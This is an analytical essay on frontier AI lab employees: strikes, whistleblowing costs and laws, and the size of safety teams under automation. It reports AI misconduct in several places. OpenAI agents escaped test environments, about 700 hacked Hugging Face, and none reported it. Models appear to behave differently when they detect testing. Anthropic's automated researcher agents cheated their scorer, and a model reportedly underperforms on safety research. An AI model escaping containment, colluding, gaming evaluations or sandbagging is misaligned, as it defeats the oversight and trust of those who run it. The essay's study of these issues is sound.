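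The case for staying also depends on whether an insider can change anything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including how carefully they train models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. This is a good argument for staying if you make those choices, but a weaker one if you are an engineer who makes training runs 2% cheaper and has no say in what the lab trains. That engineer could move to safety work at the same lab, which would keep some of the influence and remove most of the harm.

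It is odd to stay in capabilities research while hoping to fail. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the statement, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote, "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

### Strikes and unions

A strike lets worried staff show the lab what it would lose without them while, at least in theory, keeping their jobs. Welding stops when a factory's welders walk out, but in a lab full of agents, the agents can finish the experiments already under way, so a researchers' strike may barely slow the work on the first day. The disruption grows as experiments go wrong and nobody decides what to run next. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with many of their longer tasks in 2026, so this might happen fairly soon after a walkout, though the lab can hold out longer as agents improve.

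People who want lab staff to strike hope that the publicity would matter more than the lost work, since it would be extraordinary news for AI researchers to strike to stop their own project. Sceptics expect that a small strike soon would only get the strikers fired, but they think one might succeed a year or two later, when more colleagues are worried. The V and V0 example suggests that the lab might need its staff less by then.

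A union would make it easier for lab staff to act together, because members could agree in advance on what would make them stop work. It could also bargain for what researchers will need if automation succeeds, such as severance pay and faster vesting. But its members would want different things. Automation could make those with large shareholdings richer while newer staff lose their jobs, and safety researchers might oppose automation for other reasons. Some supporters of a union worry that it would put salaries ahead of the risk of extinction, which seems likely if members vote for what affects them most directly.

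Shares also make it harder to tell how many people would strike. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that a 1% better chance of survival would be worth giving up all of his equity. Thomas expected many colleagues to agree, according to Slashdot. Anyone can say this without giving anything up, and no lab's staff have yet had to make that choice.

### If rivals keep going

Even a successful strike could fail to slow AI if other labs carried on. Suppose the leading lab is four months ahead of its closest rival. If its staff win a six-week halt, the most advanced AI arrives six weeks later. If the lab is only one month ahead, the rival overtakes it during the halt and the delay is at most one month. In general, a halt at the leading lab delays the frontier by the length of the halt or of the lead, whichever is shorter. Staff at a lab that is behind can't delay the frontier this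 way.

Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a collective-action problem like the one facing researchers who help to train their lab's AI. AI may be safer if every lab slows down, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing customers and influence to less careful competitors. Workers who organised across several labs could avoid part of this problem. The statement's signers came from all the main American labs except xAI, so such a network may be possible, though stopping work together would take much more trust than signing a letter.

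They would still have no members in China. David Sacks, a prominent opponent of strict AI regulation, argues that America should allow "permissionless innovation" and deal with specific risks as they arise, because China won't wait. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks pointed to the strength of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Amodei also opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

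Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead, so America and China would have to reach a deal. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and resume it slowly only if talks failed. The plan's weak point is that China might use the pause to catch up. But Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so the gap might close more slowly than Sacks expects. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and fewer new methods to steal.

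## What a researcher risks and gains by speaking out

One researcher can issue a warning without the hundreds of people a strike takes. They can raise a concern inside the firm, report it to a regulator, warn the public while still employed, or resign and tell the public why.

### Four ways to speak out

Suppose a researcher discovers that a model passed a safety test only because someone left out the hardest cases. If the researcher told a manager, the manager could rerun the test the same afternoon. A regulator would be slower but might be able to demand the records. Newspaper readers couldn't do either, but they can make politicians pay attention.

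| | What the researcher puts at stake | What it may achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern inside the firm | Goodwill, promotion, a place on the best projects | A quick fix by people who understand the problem |
| Reporting to a regulator | The job and unvested shares, if the lab finds out | An investigation that the lab can't ignore |
| Warning the public while employed | The same, plus friendships and perhaps a lawsuit over confidential information | Political pressure, and colleagues who feel freer to speak |
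| Resigning in public | Salary and unvested shares for certain, and perhaps jobs at other labs | More attention, because giving up the job makes the warning more believable |

Talking to a manager risks the least, so it usually makes sense to try that first. But if a regulator later receives an anonymous report on the same subject, the lab will know whom to suspect. A researcher can resign publicly only once, and afterwards can no longer see what the lab is doing.

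A researcher who earns $1 million a year needn't lose much money by being fired if a rival lab hires them within a couple of months. But if no frontier lab will ever hire them again and they can earn only $200,000 outside the field, they lose $800,000 a year for as long as labs would have kept paying for their skill. By the career-value formula, that loss comes to $5.3 million if there is a 10% chance each year that AI ends demand for that skill. So most of the financial risk depends on whether other labs would still hire the researcher.

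A researcher's partner may be at risk too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of a California law, points out that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

Saying that AI is dangerous carries less stigma at a lab than at a university, where academics described fearing ridicule. Accusing one's own employer of recklessness is riskier. Many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously, even though it accused no particular lab.

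### How expected automation changes the choice

A researcher who expects AI to take over soon has less future pay to lose. But automation could also make the lab's shares far more valuable. Suppose the researcher has $4 million in unvested shares, a quarter of which vest each year, and would lose them all along with any chance of working at another frontier lab. With h again standing for the yearly chance that the skill loses its market, and a discount rate of 5%, speaking out would cost:

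| | h = 10% | h = 30% | h = 30%, and shares rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | $5.3 million | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Lost shares | $2.8 million | $1.6 million | $8.0 million |
| Total | $8.1 million | $3.9 million | $10.3 million |

If the share price stays the same, faster automation halves what a researcher loses by speaking out. But if the researcher expects the shares to be worth about 3.6 times as much when they vest, the loss is as large as it would be without the faster automation. New staff, whose shares have mostly not vested, could therefore become more cautious about speaking out as their lab gets closer to automating research, even though their careers are getting shorter.

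Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning has one chance in 1,000 of leading to a rule that reduces the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average. The rule may save nobody if it arrives after the labs have automated their research, so a researcher who believes these numbers has a strong reason to speak now. To that researcher, $8 million would seem a poor reason to stay silent. But researchers can easily overestimate their own influence, and a false alarm could make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

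Automation also leaves fewer people who know what a lab is doing. If 100 employees know about a problem and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 87%. If agents do most of the work and only ten people know, that chance falls to 18%. Each person's decision matters more, because the chance that nobody else will report the problem rises from 14% to 83%. But reporting anonymously protects them less, because the lab has only ten people to suspect.

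The agents might not report the problem either. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) describes what investigators learned about the Hugging Face breach after OpenAI disclosed it. Over several months, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped from isolated test environments, and about 700 of them followed one agent in hacking Hugging Face. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had expected some agents to inform on the others.

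These agents were taking part in the misconduct, so their silence is weak evidence of how an uninvolved agent would behave. They also left transcripts that the investigators could read afterwards. An automated lab may have fewer human witnesses but much better records, which would help only if someone willing to report misconduct had access to them.

### What happens to whistleblowers elsewhere

Research on other industries shows that employees often expose wrongdoing and often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, only 7%.

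Dyck and colleagues found only 27 employee whistleblowers, and more than a third of them hid their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% (probably 14 out of 17) alleged that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many of the named whistleblowers said they wouldn't blow the whistle again.

A larger study found similar retaliation but milder long-term effects. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) examined up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue over fraud against the US government. More than a third said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Among the 89 whose careers the researchers could trace on a networking site, the average person found another job within about a year. For 52% the new job was at least as good as the old one, and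 for 10% it was worse. A further 21% became self-employed.

Dey and colleagues also estimated that whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues, even ten years later. They inferred income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so the figure is indirect. If the AI researcher in the example lost 8% of their pay instead of 80%, the loss at h = 10% would be about $530,000 instead of $5.3 million. But rank-and-file employees bore most of the losses in the study, while managers seemed to lose little, so a junior researcher may fare worse than the average suggests.

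In the same lawsuits, whistleblowers said that employers typically ignored concerns raised inside the firm, and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. Employers probably respond better than this to internal complaints in general, because somebody whose employer listened and fixed the problem would have had no reason to sue.

Paying whistleblowers seems to increase reporting. The False Claims Act gives them 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government is a big customer and such rewards are often available, compared with 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues also found that a smaller share of suits were frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere, so the rewards don't seem to have produced a flood of bad claims. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that more people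 filed suits after court decisions increased the rewards. The government also spent longer investigating and joined a larger percentage of the cases, which suggests that the extra suits had merit.

Making dismissal less painful also encourages people to speak out. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when unemployment benefits rose sharply, workers filed more complaints with the workplace-safety regulator, which then found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was strongest at firms where retaliation was more likely. The reverse seems to have happened when North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021) reports that the selectivity of harassment complaints rose by more than 30% after the cut, a sign that more victims without a strong case kept quiet.

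Unemployment benefits won't persuade a well-paid researcher to speak out, but savings could have the effect that benefits have on other workers. Someone with $10 million in vested shares can afford to lose a job. If the studies of unemployment benefits apply to Anthropic's staff, more of them should feel free to speak out once they can sell most of their shares in spring 2027.

### Shares as a reason to stay quiet

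Owning shares can also discourage employees from speaking out, because bad news about the company reduces the value of their shares. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, the share price fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the revelation. After a fall of that size, an employee with $1 million in shares would lose $200,000, and one with $44 million, the average at Anthropic's listing, would lose $8.8 million.

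Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether companies benefit from this. They compared 663 companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with companies that faced no such allegation, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). Posner (2016) reports that during the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted rank-and-file employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, against 1.62% in the control group, and that the accused companies' average dropped to 1.67% after the misreporting came out.

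Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower had granted options on 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those with one. Employees' total option holdings were also larger at the companies without a whistleblower, at 6.14% of shares compared with 3.47%.

Call and colleagues conclude that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to keep quiet. They acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial, because they couldn't observe why anyone spoke up or stayed silent. In a discussion of their study, Sloan (2016) agrees and finds parts of the evidence puzzling. A fast-growing company might grant many stock options just because it is short of cash, and its overworked staff might be less likely to notice false accounts.

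If the effect is real, frontier labs should worry about it. When Anthropic listed, its employees held options on roughly 10% of its shares, compared with 6.14% at the companies where nobody spoke up. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure may include senior executives and former staff. Anthropic also has an ordinary reason to pay in shares, as start-ups generally do, but such pay can keep people quiet even if nobody intended it to.

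### How warnings about AI differ from reports of fraud

A researcher who warns that AI may escape human control in three years is making a prediction about work that is mostly legal. Fraud leaves evidence such as false invoices or accounts, and a court can decide whether they broke the law. No document can prove the researcher's prediction, and by the time events confirm it, the warning may be too late to help. Without a conviction, there is also no recovered money from which to pay a reward.

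Inside information also matters less here than in a typical fraud, where insiders know something that investors don't. When lab staff warn about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), their chief executives have often said much the same. Staff can add how seriously people at the lab take the danger in private, and whether the lab's conduct matches its words. Such a warning might barely move the share price, which would weaken the motive for silence that Call and colleagues propose.

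Some AI cases are much closer to fraud. A lab that hid a failed safety test or lied about its safeguards would be concealing a fact that can be checked. NPR reports that outside researchers found further incidents involving rogue agents, and that they say OpenAI knew about these and kept quiet. An employee with records of such an incident would be in much the same position as an accountant with the real figures. The workplace-safety complaints that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied may be a better comparison than fraud because they involve danger, although, as with fraud, the regulator had rules to enforce.

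### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

OpenAI's departure terms show how a lab can use shares to discourage criticism. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. Refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He had already earned these shares, so the usual advice to wait until one's shares vest would not have protected him. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story.

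In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help. Those laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signers weren't illegal.

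Speaking out did not end Kokotajlo's career in AI; he now runs the AI Futures Project. But he is one well-known example, and someone who left quietly after a manager sidelined them would not appear in any account of that period.

A dispute from January 2026 shows how hard retaliation is to identify. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the remaining staff learn from such a case that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove. That seems right whatever the reason for this dismissal, because employees deciding whether to speak out have to consider what might happen to them.

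### The resignations of 2026

Several people spoke out in one week in February 2026. An Anthropic researcher left, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Hieu Pham, who was still at OpenAI, wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". Two xAI co-founders also announced that they were leaving, though Axios doesn't link their departure to safety. Axios adds that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm to society.

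Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence before less responsible rivals did, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

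Coxon also addressed the excuse that somebody else would do the work. He asked lab researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

Two senior colleagues supported him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, wrongly gives his figure as under 10%.) Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

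Hubinger and Marks risked less than Coxon, since they kept their salaries and their views weren't far from what their chief executive had said. Yet their posts may have done as much as Coxon's to make people believe the warning. Gold and colleagues describe Coxon as relatively junior and credit Hubinger's comment with drawing attention to Coxon's post. People with an established reputation are easier to believe and also harder to punish. Dyck and colleagues saw something similar among stock analysts. Half of those who exposed a fraud were already star analysts, compared with about a tenth of others covering the same companies.

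The financial consequences for Coxon are mostly unknown. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, mentions reports that his Anthropic shares won't vest, but nobody has published how many he had or whether he still owns shares in OpenAI. The first news reports mention no punishment for Hubinger or Marks, but those reports appeared within days, too soon to show slower consequences such as being passed over for promotion.

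The attention that speaking out attracts is easier to measure than its effect. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Daily Wire cites a count of 22 politicians, three of them Republicans, who responded by calling for regulation: two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives.

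Three weeks later, bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the November election. A viral warning can change what politicians say within a day, but whether the law changes depends on many other factors.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

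Sceptics suspect that warnings from lab staff are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. The Daily Wire makes this case about Coxon and adds a second motive, regulatory capture. On this view, Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted to frighten the government into passing rules that would cripple its competitors, especially those that release their models openly.

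The article offers some evidence. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Coxon had worked there for five months at most. *The Wall Street Journal* reported his resignation as an exclusive about 20 minutes before his own post. Within 15 minutes of that post, officers of three organisations that campaign on or research AI risk had shared it. Those organisations or their affiliates had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who also invested in Anthropic.

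An exclusive means that Coxon planned the publicity, but not that Anthropic did. When a Fox interviewer asked, Coxon denied coordinating with anyone. The shared donor isn't very suspicious either. Tallinn funds a lot of work on AI risk, and people who do that work would naturally share the week's biggest story about it.

The content of the warning also fits badly with the idea that it was marketing for Anthropic. Coxon said Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Calling for a ban on the company's main source of growth would be a strange way to advertise a share sale. When CNN asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low, though a company trying to spread fear could have chosen a more alarming post.

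Still, Anthropic benefits from its reputation as the careful lab, and a resignation can support that reputation by showing that its staff take the danger seriously. The listing ten weeks later valued the company well above the June figure but below the $2 trillion Nolan said it might approach, so it doesn't show whether the resignation helped or hurt the company.

Marks's remark about senior staff can also support either side. Senior staff usually own the most shares, so they have the most reason to sound worried if warnings raise the share price, but the most to lose if warnings lead to regulation that slows the company down. Nobody has measured how a typical warning affects a lab's value.

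How much someone risks by speaking out is a better guide to their sincerity. A chief executive can mention extinction in an interview and lose nothing, while Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk. Researchers were also concerned before the share sales. Nolan notes that in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Most respondents to such surveys didn't work at a lab about to list its shares.

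People who speak out can have selfish motives other than money, such as fame or a job at a campaign group, but people who stay silent have selfish motives too, and often have more to gain. A person's motives don't determine whether their warning is true. NPR notes that not all AI researchers share Coxon's concerns, though even The Daily Wire thinks people should take them seriously. Claims about what happened inside a lab are the easiest to settle, because outsiders can check them, as METR and Redwood Research did for the Hugging Face breach.

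### What the law protects

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has some of the most specific protections for lab employees. LawAI explains that any employee can report a violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or to someone at the firm with authority to deal with it. An employee can therefore report a lab that breaks its own published safety framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a serious incident on time.

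*California SB 53* (2025) gives much narrower protection to reports about danger that breaks no law. The employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the AI giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

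It isn't clear who counts as responsible for such risks. A court might include everyone who works on information security, or only the people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. A pretraining researcher like Coxon could easily be excluded, despite knowing a lot about how quickly models are improving.

Covered employees can take concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and inform the board every quarter. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a few people can use the channel.

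The law has other gaps:

- It doesn't cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- It doesn't explicitly protect anyone who warns the public, even in an emergency.
- The attorney general has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law.
- The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which Anthropic earned in about nine seconds at its average rate over the year to September 2026.

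A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more than the fine. In a case about catastrophic risk, the law also shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which would help someone in a dispute like the one over the OpenAI executive's dismissal.

New York, by contrast, dropped a section protecting employees, including contractors, from the final version of its RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and substantial dangers to public health or safety, even when only one person is at risk, so the removal matters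 less than it might seem. The general law may protect a researcher who reports lawful but dangerous work better than California's AI law does.

Illinois has also passed an AI safety law, which Governor JB Pritzker described as protecting "workers who report concerns". His summary does not specify which workers or which concerns the law covers.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people who work with AI developers can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU's general whistleblowing rules, unlike California's, also protect whistleblowers' relatives. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

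The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps in the United States. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In August the protections were still only a proposal, and Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the best chance of a vote on them.

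The bill would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It sets no minimum of 50 casualties. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. The amendment would cover contractors too. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the breach and told a government body.

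Legal protection may not be enough. Congress gave whistleblowers at listed companies new protection in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it changed how often employees exposed fraud. Rewards seemed to work better, but they would be hard to copy for AI safety. SB 53's largest penalty for a developer is $1 million, so even a 30% share would pay $300,000, a small fraction of the $8.1 million at stake in the example.

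Anthropic's stock-market listing may have given researchers a more lucrative way to speak out. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, Posner explains, and a listed lab that lied to investors about its safety problems could face penalties far above California's limit. A $100 million penalty would earn the whistleblower $10 million to $30 million. A researcher would get nothing for reporting risks that the lab had honestly disclosed but was taking anyway.

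## Who does safety work and whether labs keep them

Safety staff look for dangers full-time, whereas most whistleblowers come across one while doing some other job. Safety staff test what people can make a model do, study how models work inside, develop training that makes models behave as intended, and build systems that monitor agents at work. A lab may need many more of these people if AI speeds up the rest of the lab more than it speeds them up, but it may decide it needs fewer if AI seems to do their work well enough.

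### How many there are

The fullest count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers worldwide were doing technical safety research and about 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy and campaigning. For 2022, the same author estimated about 300 and 100.

A later estimate covers only the labs. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*.

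The largest government group is probably Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article republished by The Star. The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and funding of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

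| | Technical safety staff, 2025 count | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | – |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 (Olson, March 2026) |
| xAI | not listed | two or three (Olson, March 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | more than 100 (its own figure) |
| METR | 31 | – |
| Apollo Research | 19 | – |
| Redwood Research | 10 | – |

There is no reliable figure for the share of labs' research staff who work on safety. Olson's 3.4% is a share of all employees, including sales and legal staff. The share would be nearly 7% if half of the 11,000 employees were researchers and engineers and all 373 safety staff were among them, but both assumptions are guesses.

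### Why the counts disagree

The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. Hiring in the roughly six months between them may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. The 2025 count includes only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what they call an intuitive guess. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, content moderation and policy are different jobs. An engineer who builds a filter against questions about nerve gas might appear in one count but not the other.

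Some readers of the 2025 count thought its figures for the labs were low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen between the two versions. That reader reckoned that if the current estimate is too low by as much, the true number is 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The author replied that the increases came partly from including more organisations and partly from changing the method.

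That change also makes the growth rate unreliable. The author estimates that technical staff grew 21% a year, but assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, which leaves out hiring by existing organisations. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years would be 26% a year.

Research and engineering staff across the AI sector have grown by 23% a year since 2022, according to data reported by Fortune (2026), so safety has roughly kept up with the sector. But in the same data, staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind. Unless the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic grew far faster than the field as a whole, their share of those labs' research staff has fallen.

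*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found that safety's share of publications trended clearly downward at Anthropic and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The decline may reflect Anthropic's product teams publishing more rather than a change in safety's share of the company's work.

### When AI speeds up one side more than the other

Developers find it easiest to automate work that they can check with little effort. In April 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.5 model had helped optimise the chips it runs on, and that one of the changes made it generate text more than 20% faster, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anyone can confirm the speedup by timing the model before and after the change, but there is no such simple test of whether a model is honest.

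Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. One reason is that a model can't fake solving a hard coding problem, but a model with bad intentions can behave well whenever it notices a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognized the test in 29% of transcripts, while the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Another reason is that alignment involves questions that have no agreed answer, such as what a model should do when two people it works for give conflicting instructions.

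The difference is one of degree. Models cheat on capability tests too, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face, and some safety research has benchmarks. But if Lermen is broadly right, the effect on staffing could be large.

Suppose a lab gives safety 10% of its researchers and 10% of its chips, and AI then multiplies capabilities output by ten and safety output by three. The lab used to produce one unit of safety work for every nine of capabilities work. Now it produces one for every thirty. Using the exponents from Kwa's rule of thumb for people and chips,

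safety output ÷ capabilities output = (3/10) × (safety people ÷ capabilities people)^0.55 × (safety chips ÷ capabilities chips)^0.45.

To return to one in nine, the lab would have to move people, chips or both:

| What the lab moves | Safety's share before | Share needed | Capabilities output, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | – | 10 times |
| People and chips together | 10% | 27% of each | 8.1 times |
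| People only | 10% | 50% of people | 7.3 times |
| Chips only | 10% | 62% of chips | 6.8 times |

A lab loses the least capabilities output by moving both researchers and chips to safety, because the extra researchers need chips for their experiments. Even then, the lab has to nearly triple safety's share and give up about a fifth of its capabilities output. A lab in a close race may not want to do that, although its capabilities output would still be eight times what it was before.

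Managers could also use the same numbers to justify layoffs. If they want only as much safety work as before, they now need a third of the people and chips, so a safety team of ten could shrink to three or four. Whether automation makes safety staff scarce depends on both how good AI is at safety work and how much of that work the lab wants. A lab has reason to want more if stronger models are more dangerous, if the law requires evidence of safety, or if its capabilities researchers would quit over neglected safety work.

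The original ratio is not special, either. Some safety problems need solving only once, however fast capabilities research moves, while others grow faster than capabilities do. For example, a model that can hack its own monitor needs a much better monitor.

A lab that lets AI do its safety research still needs people who can tell when the AI does it badly. If the lab has already dismissed those people, it could mistake bad work for good. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A manager who judged the model by its coding would have had no reason to expect that.

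### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In the best-known attempt to automate safety research, nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 far outscored two human researchers at getting a weak model to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the stronger one for a future AI that is smarter than they are. Anthropic described the experiment in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026.

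The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the strong model did as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. The weak teacher was a version of the open model Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a version with 4 billion. Each copy of Claude had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings with the others and a server that scored its ideas. Each also got a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start.

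The two people spent a week improving four of the most promising earlier methods and scored 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two researchers paid $1 million a year each would cost a lab about $38,000 for the week.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Even at ten hours a day, the two people would have worked only 140 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also make many more attempts, each scored automatically. Anthropic thinks this volume of attempts may make up for weak judgement about which ideas are promising.

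The methods varied in how well they worked on other tasks. The best one, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement, although Anthropic tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

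The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but somebody had to look for them, and a subtler trick in a problem without a clear score would be harder to catch.

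Anthropic concludes in a one-line summary on its *Alignment Science Blog* that automating "this kind of research is already practical". That is fair if "this kind" means research with a single objective score. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less tidy. It expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to checking results, so the agents may replace researchers who mainly tune methods and make those who are good at checking results more valuable.

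In a follow-up in August, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common failures, such as deceiving or flattering users. This extended automation from one well-defined problem to several that matter in practice, but agents working towards a benchmark can still improve the score more than the behaviour it measures.

### Pay and movement between employers

Safety jobs at labs pay much better than government ones. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the UK institute earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. At that salary, it would take 225 years to earn $44 million, the average employee's holding at Anthropic's listing. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares.

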